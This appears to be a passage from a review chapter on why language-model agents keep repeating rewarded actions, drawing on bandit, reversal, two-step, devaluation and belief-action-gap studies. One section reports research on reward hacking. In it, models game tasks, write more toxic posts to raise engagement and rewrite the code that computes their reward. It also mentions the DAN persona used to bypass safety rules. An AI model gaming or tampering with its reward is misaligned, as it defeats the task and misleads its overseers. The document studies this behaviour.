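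Gemini keeps repeating the action for a different reason. It learns about as much from a loss as from a win, but its inverse temperature is 8.5, compared with 1.3 for people. After five wins and one loss, its value for E is 0.31, and the softmax rule gives it a 93 per cent chance of repeating E. After the same outcomes, a person's value for E is negative, and the chance of repeating it is only 34 per cent. Telling a model to take losses more seriously might therefore help DeepSeek more than Gemini.

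The last column of the table uses the paper's other fitted model, in which each result also moves the value of the planet the player didn't choose, in the opposite direction and usually by less. This makes sense in a game where one planet tends to be good when the other is bad. Five wins on E lower V's value below zero even though the player has never tried V, so E's value has further to fall before V looks better. The order of the players stays the same, but DeepSeek now needs 44 losses instead of 15. The paper doesn't report which model fits the choices better.

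The numbers depend too much on the fitted model to be read as facts about how the language models work. Wang, Ward and Zhang also warn that the rates aren't psychological constants. For example, a very high learning rate for wins might mean that a player has recognised a change of phase, which the equations don't represent. DeepSeek's low rate for losses could also partly reflect a habit of repeating the last choice, which the equations leave out, as could the rates that other researchers fitted to Claude v1.3. Even in people, learning rates estimated from reversal tasks are not very stable. Schaaf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which their reliability between sessions ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

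The prompt also required the models to answer with exactly one character, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. The paper doesn't say whether Gemini or GPT-5.2 could reason privately before answering. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how o3-mini chose its moves in Frogger.

### When one failure is conclusive

A loss in the planet game is weak evidence of a change, so it is hard to say how soon a model should switch. The answer is clearer when a correct choice always succeeds, because one failure then proves that something has changed.

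Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task of this kind. The model learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. From time to time, all four correct answers reversed without warning. The first error after a reversal is unavoidable, but a learner that understands the task can then switch its answers to the other three words at once. A learner that keeps a separate value for each word has to get each one wrong before correcting it.

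The researchers sorted sessions by whether the model did better than chance on the next word after that first error. In the successful sessions, models were right about 80 per cent of the time on this word and people more than 90 per cent. These figures partly reflect the sorting, since only sessions with a high score on that word counted as successful. The share of successful sessions is more informative. It was higher for people than for models, and it rose with size among the open-weight models. A group that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better than the open-weight models, though this comparison included only 27 sessions. In the remaining sessions, the models recovered slowly, as a learner with separate values would.

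When rewards change in a regular enough pattern, it can be right to switch actions immediately after a reward. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a game in which one of two options always gives a reward, and the rewarded option changes every two rounds. A player using win-stay, lose-shift wins only about half the rounds. Winning more requires noticing the pattern and switching after the second reward in a row. The researchers tested 16 models, including the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, and report significant limitations in the models' ability to do this.

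Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models in a setting closer to how people use agents. The agents did scheduling tasks with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session, without notice in the prompt. The models reasoned at medium effort where the service offered that setting.

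The hardest change was to a group that had not worked earlier in the session. The table shows how often the agents completed the task in the turns after this change, and in the same turns of a matching session without a change.

| Model | No change (%) | Change to a new group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 39 |

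GPT-5.5 did best partly because it didn't settle into a fixed routine. After this change, only about a quarter of its calls went to the working group, and in half its turns it called all three. Calling several tools is slower, but it is sensible when any one of them may fail without warning. The other three models more often settled into a fixed routine, and when that routine left out the working group, they could go on calling tools that no longer worked.

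Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main measure multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from dropping extra calls, because it had usually completed the tasks without the instruction. DeepSeek had called no working tool in 36 per cent of turns after a change to a new group, and this fell to zero with the instruction. DeepSeek could therefore leave a failed routine when told to, though it often hadn't done so unprompted.

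The same instruction would be poor advice in the planet game, where it would make a player leave the better planet after one visit in five. It also helped the two weaker models only a little, raising Gemini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. After a change to a new group, the share of MiMo's turns without a working tool rose from 34 to 44 per cent.

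## How the behaviour compares with habit, planning and reward pursuit in reinforcement learning

An agent that keeps calling a tool after the tool has stopped working resembles a person acting out of habit. Psychologists distinguish habit from planning with two experiments, the two-step task and outcome devaluation. Both create situations where an action that has just earned a reward, or has earned many, is the wrong one to take next.

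### The two-step task

In the text version that Binz and Schulz wrote for GPT-3, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and the other planet 30 per cent of the time. Each planet has two aliens, and the player trades with one, receiving either treasure or junk. An alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 25 and 75 per cent and drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

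Suppose the player boards the ship that usually goes to planet X, but it lands on planet Y, where the player finds treasure. A model-free player credits boarding that ship and boards it again. A model-based player credits planet Y and switches to the ship that usually goes there. In this case, a player who plans drops an action immediately after it led to a reward.

The update rule from the worked example shows how large the difference is. To keep it simple, give each planet a single alien, start every estimate at 0.5, and use a learning rate of 0.3. The treasure raises the model-free player's value for the ship to X to 0.65 and leaves the other ship at 0.5. The model-based player raises its value for planet Y to 0.65 and works out what each ship is worth from where it leads:

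Ship to X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545

Ship to Y: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.605

The table gives the chance of boarding the same ship again under the softmax rule with β = 3. A transition is common if the ship reached the chosen planet and rare if it didn't. The last row is for a player that ignores rewards and adds a bonus of b = 1 to its last choice.

| Player | Treasure, common | Treasure, rare | Junk, common | Junk, rare |
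|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Model-based | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Repetition bonus only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The three players show different patterns, so the task can also separate planning from plain repetition. But neither ship is fully reliable, so the model-based differences are small and an experimenter needs many rounds to detect them.

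People's choices show a mixture. The usual model of them, which Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe in detail, gives each ship the value

w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value + ρ·L

where w is the weight on planning, ρ is a repetition bonus and L marks the last choice, as in the worked example. In the example, even with no bonus, a player with w = 0.5 still prefers the ship to X after the rare treasure. The weight on planning has to exceed about 0.71 before the player prefers Y. An agent can therefore plan to a considerable extent and still repeat a rewarded action when planning alone would have advised against it.

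### GPT-3 and CogBench

GPT-3 played 200 games of 20 rounds. Rare transitions made it less likely to repeat its choice of ship after finding treasure, and more likely to repeat it after finding junk. This is the model-based pattern, and Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 took a deliberate approach to the task. They were surprised, because GPT-3 had given the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions of a well-known test of reflection.

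The sizes of their statistical tests imply that they compared rare transitions with common ones, in 1,984 rounds that followed treasure and 1,816 that followed junk. If so, the result means that after finding treasure, GPT-3 repeated its choice less often when the transition had been rare than when it had been common. It may still have repeated its choice more often than it switched. The same numbers imply that GPT-3 found treasure in about 52 per cent of rounds, compared with about half for random play.

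The wording of the task may also have helped. The prompt names each ship by its destination, and each line of the history records the ship, the planet where it landed, the alien and the result. A model can find the most recent line with treasure and choose the ship named after the planet in that line. Its choices would look model-based even if it had not learned how often ships land on a different planet from the one they are named after.

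Copying planet names wouldn't by itself explain GPT-3's choices. The last line contains the chosen planet's name twice after a common transition, and each planet's name once after a rare one. Copying should therefore make GPT-3 less likely to repeat its choice after a rare transition than after a common one, whether it found treasure or junk. But when it found junk, GPT-3 was more likely to repeat its choice after a rare transition, so the outcome must have mattered. Judging by the test statistics, the transition's effect was less than half as strong after junk as after treasure, which is what a mixture of copying and responding to the outcome would produce.

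Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran the same task on 35 models in *CogBench*, with 100 games per model by default. They scored each model on how model-based it was, meaning how much a reward's effect on repetition depended on whether the transition was common or rare. A random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. They plot the scores of individual models without giving the numbers, but report that the proprietary models able to solve the task were at least as model-based as people, and that GPT-4 scored well above people.

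Larger models had higher scores. The amount of training data and the inclusion of code made no clear difference. The researchers also tried prompts that asked for reasoning on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score by 65 per cent, and asking the model to "take a step back" and state the relevant principles before applying them raised it by 119 per cent. These models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer reasoning models work through a problem without being told to, so they may well score higher, but that is an extrapolation.

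A model can score high and still repeat itself often. Adding a repetition bonus to the model-based player in the table above would raise all four of its numbers but leave most of the pattern intact, so GPT-4 could be more model-based than people and still have a strong tendency to repeat its last choice. The model-free player and the player with only a repetition bonus would both score 0, although only the model-free player follows rewards.

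Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that success on the task can indicate model-based behaviour. This seems inconsistent with their own description of the design, in which model-free and model-based players earn the same amount on average. More capable models may simply be better at both choosing aliens and planning. In Frogger, by contrast, a player that looks ahead should do much better than one that repeats what worked in the last lane.

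### What Centaur's predictions can show

Da Pelo and colleagues use newer models to predict people's choices instead of having the models play the task. They focus on Centaur, the version of Llama trained for such predictions. Centaur's creators had used the two-step task as important evidence that it might be a general model of human cognition. It predicted people's choices well even when the task's story involved a magic carpet instead of a spaceship, and in simulated play it showed a range of model-free and model-based behaviour similar to people's.

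Da Pelo and colleagues object that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model makes them in the same way. To support this, they gave five general-purpose models a file about the task's rewards and had them predict 300 human decisions. The models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, didn't have Centaur's special training. Their scores convert to a typical probability of 56 to 58 per cent for the person's actual choice, compared with 60 per cent for Centaur, 54 per cent for the mixture model and 50 per cent for guessing.

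The comparison with Centaur has two weaknesses. Centaur's figure comes directly from its output probabilities, while Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the other models' figures by asking for each choice 150 times, and they warn against treating the two measures as equivalent. The file also contained reward information about the current round. When the researchers removed this information, the typical probability for the two models they report fell to between 50 and 51 per cent. If the file revealed a result that the person hadn't yet seen, the models had an unfair advantage, and their near-match with Centaur is weak evidence of how easy people's choices are to predict.

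The logical objection doesn't depend on this experiment, because many different procedures can produce the same choices. Centaur's failures to switch machines also show that a model that predicts adaptive choices well may not make them itself.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and give Centaur a score of zero for having a planning mechanism, because it produces each choice in a single pass through the network and has no explicit table of where actions lead. But those design features don't establish that Centaur lacks such a mechanism. Llama 3 70B has no explicit component for prediction errors either, yet researchers found a feature inside it that behaves much like one. Determining whether Centaur computes where an action leads requires examining its internal activity.

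### Learning algorithms that arise through training

An agent trained by a model-free method also does not have to act from habit. The clearest example is the recurrent network in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, which learned to play slot machines while its weights were frozen. Wang and colleagues trained another such network on a simplified two-step task. The network chose between two actions, each of which led to its usual place 75 per cent of the time. One place gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the better place varied from game to game.

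The training algorithm was model-free, but the network showed the model-based pattern in new games with its weights frozen, switching actions after a reward that followed a rare transition. The algorithm, which changed the weights slowly across many games, had therefore produced a second learning procedure that operated within each game through the network's changing internal state.

However, the network may not have looked ahead. The connections between actions and places stayed the same throughout training, so a fixed rule would be enough to produce this pattern: if the last place gave a reward, take the action that usually leads there, and otherwise take the other action. A network that had stored this rule would be using the last place and its reward as a cue. Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern has other interpretations. Behaviour on the two-step task can rule out a simple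 habit of repeating whatever was rewarded, but not a more elaborate habit.

Their other experiments show how closely a learned procedure can fit its training. In one, the chances of two machines paying out changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. The network behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the faster games, and its regret was lower than that of a value update with the best fixed rate. In another, nine machines paid 1, a tenth paid 5, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount revealing which machine paid 5. The network chose the eleventh machine once, for a small payout, and then chose the machine that paid 5.

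Networks trained on pairs of machines whose chances of reward always added up to 100 per cent did worse when the chances were independent. If a language model has learned a procedure for using rewards, that procedure should also suit the data it was trained on. If that data contained few written rewards that soon became misleading, the model may not have learned when to disregard them. This might help explain why capable models are slow to leave an option after the rewards change, though nobody can check it without knowing much more about their training data.

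Reasoning models raise the same issue, since some of their training also rewards results without specifying how to reach them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) examines when such training should lead an agent to think before acting. It adds "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the world, to the standard mathematical description of an agent. In this account, thinking selects among behaviours the agent's network already contains, and a thought action can amount to improving the plan before continuing. Thinking would therefore help a Frogger agent only if its network already contained something like "wait for the car to pass" and the thinking selected it.

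### Outcome devaluation

The other test, outcome devaluation, makes a reward worthless after an agent has learned to earn it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains how this distinguishes goal-directed actions from habitual ones. A person chooses a goal-directed action for the outcome they expect, so they should stop once that outcome has no value, whereas a habitual action continues because a cue triggers it regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

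Suppose pressing a lever has earned an agent three apples, each worth a point, and the experimenter then announces that apples are worth nothing. The update rule changes a value only when a new result arrives, so the lever's value stays at 0.657, as in the worked example, and the agent still has a 0.88 chance of pressing it instead of trying an untested alternative. A planning agent would stop pressing the lever immediately.

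The experimenter shows no results during the test, because otherwise the agent could learn from each worthless apple. This is the main difference from the reversal tasks, where the agent saw the result of every choice. An agent that keeps making the old choice after a reversal might be acting from habit, but it might also be learning slowly or reasonably waiting for more evidence. In a devaluation test, the agent has no need to wait, because the experimenter has already told it exactly what changed.

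Continued lever pressing could still result from an unusually strong habit, or from knowledge of outcomes too weak to override an ordinary one. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned rewarded responses as well as other people did. The patients knew less about which response earned which outcome, and more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. Either cause could explain these results. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through very long practice and failed each time. They take these failures as evidence for the weak-knowledge explanation.

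When a language-model agent moves up into a car, repetition may have strengthened "up", or the agent may have failed to predict what "up" would do this time. Better knowledge of the outcome would fix only the second problem.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to separate the two in a language-model agent. The experimenter trains two identical copies of the agent to give rewarded responses to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then removes the outcome's value, either by telling the agent that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. If the agent keeps responding anyway, its behaviour is insensitive to the change in value. The table lists their predictions for an insensitive agent.

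| Cause | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after brief and long training | Impaired | Agent stays insensitive |
| Excess habit | Insensitivity only after long training | Intact | Agent becomes sensitive again |

The researchers describe the experiment and its predictions but report no results. A language model has read a great deal about habits, including that long practice strengthens them, so it might reproduce this pattern without having a habit. To check for this, they would ask other language models to predict the results beforehand, and would compare the trained agent with an untrained copy that only reads a description of the training. They put most weight on the last column of the table, which covers silencing part of the network.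 Silencing doesn't change the text the model is given, so what it has read about habits can't explain a change in its behaviour. But this test requires finding separate components for habit and planning inside the model, and these may not exist.

This proposal concerns agents whose weights have changed. For an agent like the one in Frogger, an experimenter could adapt the test by writing a short or long history of rewarded actions into the prompt, then announcing that the reward has lost its value. The smallest Gemma model became more fixed on a button the more often the history repeated it. This resembles the prediction of excess habit after longer training, although that experiment included no devaluation.

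An announcement in a prompt is close to an instruction, so a model that stops might only be following an implied request. The silent version avoids this problem. Frogger is also a poor game for the test, because moving up is still the only way to get the frog home when points are worthless. A task with two kinds of reward and no other goal would work better.

### Repeating a rewarded action and pursuing reward

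Reinforcement means that past rewards make an action more likely. An agent whose goal is reward chooses actions because it expects them to increase its reward, and these may include actions it has never tried. Suppose a Frogger agent learns that it can edit the file that stores its score. Earlier rewards for moving up would not make it more likely to edit the file. An agent whose goal was a high score would have a reason to edit it at the first opportunity.

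Studies of reward hacking come closer to this question. Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. In-context reward hacking develops while the model is in use, with no change to its weights. Pan, Jones and colleagues introduced the term in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one example, a model sees how its earlier social media posts performed and writes more controversial ones, which increases engagement but also toxicity. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid and colleagues let models including GPT-4o and o1-preview reflect on earlier attempts at a task and try again. The models sometimes found ways to game the task that they might not have found on a first attempt.

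In both cases, the model does more than repeat earlier actions. To write a new, more controversial post, it has to work out what made the earlier posts successful. GPT-4.1 similarly used the scores of its earlier attempts to find new solutions to number puzzles, without any hacking. But the goal may come from the prompt. A model that is told to increase engagement and does so by bad means has pursued the objective it was given, and might not pursue reward otherwise.

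Cases where models change the reward itself suggest reward pursuit more strongly. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks where they could get the reward without doing the work. Afterwards the models occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. An agent whose goal is reward might do this, and it goes well beyond repeating an earlier action.

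Schulz and Scheuber's 2026 review also cautions that training by reward may strengthen a character the model knows from text, such as an AI that cheats. They cite a reasoning model that researchers rewarded for giving bad advice. In its reasoning, it then more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona people use to get models to ignore their safety rules. A model could tamper with its reward because such a character would, without otherwise aiming at reward. Denison and colleagues did not test whether an untrained copy would behave the same way after reading about the training, so their result does not rule this out.

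Repetition is much weaker evidence than tampering that an agent's goal is reward, because copying, learned values and sensible exploitation can each produce repetition without that goal. When repetition reduces reward, it counts somewhat against the goal. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing planets that had stopped giving rewards and won fewer rounds than it would have by tossing a coin. An agent that pursued reward competently would have switched sooner, though an incompetent one might not have.

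Researchers can easily read too much into this kind of persistence. In one study that Schulz and Scheuber review, chatbots set their own bets on a losing slot machine, and the study described them as addicted. But in half of the prompt versions, the chatbots were told that the machine might have hidden patterns, so those that kept betting could have been looking for one.

o3-mini's replies in Frogger are similarly ambiguous. It may have cited its last reward because it was pursuing points, or only because the reward indicated that the frog was making progress. A modified game could distinguish these explanations by awarding a point each time the frog stepped back and forth on the safe starting row. An agent pursuing points would stay on that row, while one trying to beat the game would still try to cross the traffic.

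## The view that the agent reads the state but fails to act on it, and what reasoning changes

In a game of Frogger, o3-mini considered moving right to a safer position on a log, but rejected the idea and made a fatal move up instead. The model may have misjudged the danger, or it may have had all the information it needed for the better move and failed to use it. Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when a model states the right analysis and then takes a different action.

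If the agent repeats moves because it reads the state but fails to act on it, a clearer description of the state won't help much, because the model already has that information. To test this, a researcher has to check the model's analysis separately from its action, either by grading its written reasoning or by looking for information about the state in its internal activity.

### A correct calculation and the wrong button

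Schmied and colleagues graded the written reasoning of Gemma 2 27B in the button bandit. They told the model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's UCB value and press the button with the highest value. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They didn't use the 2B and 9B models because these struggled with the calculation.

The researchers counted the model's working as correct if it gave the highest value to the button with the highest true UCB value. The values themselves didn't have to match, since the model was bad at logarithms and square roots. The researchers then sorted the presses into best, greedy and other. The best button has the highest UCB value, and the greedy button has the highest value among those already tried. If a button was both, pressing it counted as best. The table shows the percentage of all presses in each group.

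| Working | Best button | Greedy button | Another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

The top row adds up to 90 per cent correct working, although the paper's text gives 87 per cent and its appendix 89. When the working was correct, the model pressed the greedy button 64 per cent of the time (58.1 out of 90.3) and the best button only 24 per cent.

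The gap Schmied and colleagues measured is mainly a failure to try new buttons. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value, so it presses every button once before repeating any. Once the model has tried them all, the greedy button is always the best one, and pressing it counts as best. Every press in the greedy column therefore happened while at least one button was still untried. The working was also easy to get right in these cases, because the model only had to notice that a button was untried.

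In the paper's example reply, the model has pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gives blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47 (its own formula gives 1.58 and 1.62), and it gives the other buttons infinity, with a note that it will explore them later. It then writes that green has the highest value, despite the infinite values it has just listed, and presses green. If this reply is typical, the model acts on its conclusion but draws the wrong conclusion from its list of values.

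A misunderstanding of the task is an unlikely cause. In preliminary tests, the researchers told the model to prioritise untried buttons and added that an infinite value always beats a finite one. They report similar results but give no numbers. In the ordinary games, the models also tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses.

The analysis made some difference, as the model pressed the best button 24 per cent of the time after correct working and 6 per cent after wrong working. But the bandit task has no changing state, so it can't show whether a model would locate a car correctly and still walk into it.

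### Looking for the state inside the model

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a task in which the right move depends on where the agent is. The model moved around a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a goal and a locked door, which it could pass only after fetching a key. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, but no earlier positions, actions or rewards. The study can therefore show whether a model fails to use what it knows about the state, but not whether earlier rewards make this failure more likely.

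The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict facts about the state from the model's internal activity. Just before the model began to reason, the probes always predicted correctly whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, even in states they hadn't been trained on. They predicted the agent's exact cell 35 per cent of the time and came within one cell 95.5 per cent of the time. At the end of the reasoning, they were right about the key and the door about 89 per cent of the time and came within one cell 61 per cent of the time. The agent's position became harder to predict, perhaps because the model's activity by then had more to do with its next move.

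To compare this information with the model's moves, Okcu and colleagues used its choices to estimate the value it assigned to each state. Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20 per cent chance that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 1 from either. On average, up is worth 1.6 and right is worth 1. If the model moves right, the belief-action gap is the difference, 0.6. If the cell were certain, the best moves would be up from A and right from B, for an average of 1.8. The extra 0.2 is the loss from uncertainty about the state, which the researchers count separately.

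When the model had to move without reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467. After reasoning, it averaged 0.268, but the loss from not knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So reasoning made the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs better, even though those beliefs looked less precise.

These numbers depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the researchers misjudged the model's preferences. The researchers also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale.

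The examples closest to the Frogger mistake are three moves into walls. When the researchers asked about the same grid in a separate query, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. They present these cases as illustrations and don't report how common they were. A direct question about a wall may also lead the model to use information that it hadn't used while planning its route.

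### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also cut off the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose at once. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The researchers define the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changes. It typically came halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When the model stated its decision explicitly, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after the commitment point.

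When the model changed its preferred move during reasoning, it was rarely because it had corrected a mistake about the state. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked it six questions about the state at successive points in the reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model went from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases it answered all six questions correctly, which fits the view that the model reads the state but doesn't act on it. In the other 95 it got at least one answer wrong, so misreading the state may have contributed to more than half of these bad changes.

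To test what controls the choice, the researchers joined the prompt from one decision to the start of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. The move it had originally made for the grid in the prompt got 13 to 17 per cent. The reasoning outweighed the grid, even though the whole grid was still in the prompt. A tenth of the reasoning was enough, which is odd because the model's preference is usually weak at that stage.

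Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move could also change its decision. The model always switched to that move when its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 per cent of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the model's first choice in about 10 per cent of cases.

o3-mini's Frogger replies contain sentences that might work in a similar way, such as the one about having been rewarded for moving upward. If such a sentence also appears in the model's reasoning, it might tip the choice towards "up" after a correct description of the cars. But the sentence in the grid experiment stated the answer outright, and the researchers forced a choice immediately afterwards, so the model had no chance to disagree with it. Nobody would need to add anything unusual to test this in Frogger. A researcher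 could delete the sentence about the reward from o3-mini's reasoning, if OpenAI made that reasoning available, and see whether the move changed.

Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect than editing its text. The researchers could predict fairly well from the activity near the end of the reasoning how decided the model was. But when they pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more than with a random push. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move 21 per cent of the time. Information that a probe can read in a model's activity may therefore play little part in its choice. This weakens any claim that a model "knew" better because a probe could find the answer.

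### Changing the fact that should decide the action

Another way to test whether an agent acts on its state is to change the one fact that should decide its action, and then change something irrelevant. The action should change only in the first case. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, calls this property causal state binding.

In these tests, the model read about an event and chose one of six actions: pick option A, pick option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. A program set the correct answer before the model replied and didn't reveal it. Jia ran the tests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Mistral-7B, collected 126,000 answers from each model, and compared the full prompt with several controls.

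Removing the fields that describe the state lowered accuracy by an average of 55 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 90 points when the decisive information came from a different event. In a third control, a program chose each action as often as the model had overall, but without seeing the state, and its accuracy was 59 points lower. This control helps judge the copying view, because an agent that only reproduced its usual mix of actions would score just as badly.

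When Jia removed only the decisive fact, accuracy fell by an average of 4 points, probably because the fact could still be inferred from the rest of the prompt. A stricter removal, tested on the largest Qwen model, lowered accuracy from 99.8 to 3.7 per cent.

Jia also tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max. Both chose correctly every time, whether given the full state or only the decisive field. But this field contained the code for the correct action, so the models needed only to copy it. When the field came from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96 per cent of the time and Qwen3-Max 53 per cent. Like gpt-oss-20b with its transplanted reasoning, they acted on text from another situation. However, following the field was reasonable if nothing in the prompt showed that it came from a different event.

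A simple check outside the model prevented most of these errors. Before accepting an action, a program tested whether the decisive field belonged to the current event, and deferred if it didn't. The share of answers that followed the wrong field fell to 3.3 per cent for both models. A Frogger program could use a similar check to reject a move into an occupied square, though the program would then do part of the model's job.

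Jia's causal state binding score also helped to predict success in more realistic work. Six models had to name the files that needed changing for 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, but didn't have to fix the problems. An attempt succeeded if its first three files included a correct one and it broke no constraint. Predictions based on information such as the model's confidence and the agreement between its repeated answers ranked a success above a failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding the causal state binding score raised this to 93.5 per cent.

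These results are evidence against a general inability to act on the state, because the models usually chose accordingly when the prompt made explicit what mattered. In Frogger, the model has to work out which of the many coordinates in the prompt matter, and Jia's tests leave out most of that work.

### Whether more reasoning helps

In the grid world, reasoning brought gpt-oss-20b's moves closer to its estimated preferences, but about half of the reasoning came after the model had settled on a move. More such reasoning would help only if it came before the model settled on a move or led it to reconsider. The Frogger scores don't establish whether more reasoning helps, because o3-mini did worse at high effort than at medium effort when it couldn't see the rewards, and it played only one game in each setting.

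Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared language models with people who had played the same bandit games in earlier experiments. They tested o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with different amounts of thinking. They also tested three models without reasoning training (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), telling them in some runs to choose immediately and in others to think out loud first.

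To describe the choices, the researchers used the softmax rule from the worked example, with a bonus ρ for the last choice and a new term for uncertainty:

P(option) = exp(β[Q + φS + ρL]) / the sum of the same expression over all options

S is the player's uncertainty about an option's average payout, and L again marks the last choice. The player seeks out uncertain options when φ is positive, which the researchers call directed exploration, and avoids them when φ is negative. Q and S come from a learning rule that gives a new payout more weight when the player is more uncertain.

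The easier game had two machines with fixed average payouts and lasted ten rounds. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini explored less randomly than at low effort and sought out uncertain options more than people did. With more thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved closer to the human level of seeking out uncertain options but did not exceed it.

Thinking out loud had a less consistent effect on repetition. When they did not think out loud, the three models without reasoning training repeated their choices less than people did. When they did, DeepSeek-V3's tendency to repeat rose above the human level, while GPT-4o mini still showed no tendency to repeat. Reasoning can therefore make a model explore more deliberately without making it less repetitive.

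The harder game had four machines and lasted 300 rounds. The machines' average payouts began at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and drifted towards 50, with random changes. Without those changes, a machine's distance from 50 would have halved about every 42 rounds, so a player who found the 80-point machine early could not rely on it for long. This makes the game a better test of whether a model will leave an action that used to earn the most.

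More thinking again made o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash less random and more responsive to uncertainty, but neither explored uncertain machines effectively. Thinking out loud had a similar effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, although their φ stayed negative. A player with a negative φ avoids machines it hasn't tried for a while, because it has become less sure of their payouts. It tends to stay with familiar machines even if it has no tendency to repeat choices for their own sake. Avoiding uncertainty is therefore another possible cause of repetition, and the simpler rules used in most of the other studies can't detect it.

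A player with a strong tendency to repeat can still explore well. People clearly tended to repeat their choices in this game, yet they had the lowest regret. Thinking brought some models close to the human level in certain conditions. In a check of their method, Zhang and colleagues used typical human values of about 0.17 for β, 0.88 for φ and 5.4 points for ρ. With these values, the tendency to repeat multiplies the odds of choosing the last machine again by about 2.5. The preference for uncertain machines outweighs this once the player is about 6 points less certain of another machine with the same estimated payout.

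ρ can be positive even without a habit of repeating choices. When the researchers fitted the same rule to UCB, Thompson sampling and a mostly greedy algorithm, all three appeared to have such a habit, although none includes a term for repetition. They keep choosing the same machine because its estimated payout remains the best. A language model's ρ could likewise be positive because the fitted rule poorly describes how the model estimates payouts.

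The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. The experiments on chemical reactions used newer models, including GPT-5.4, and reasoning made those models stay even closer to combinations they had already tried. A newer model with more reasoning therefore won't necessarily repeat itself less.

### Shorter histories and better memories

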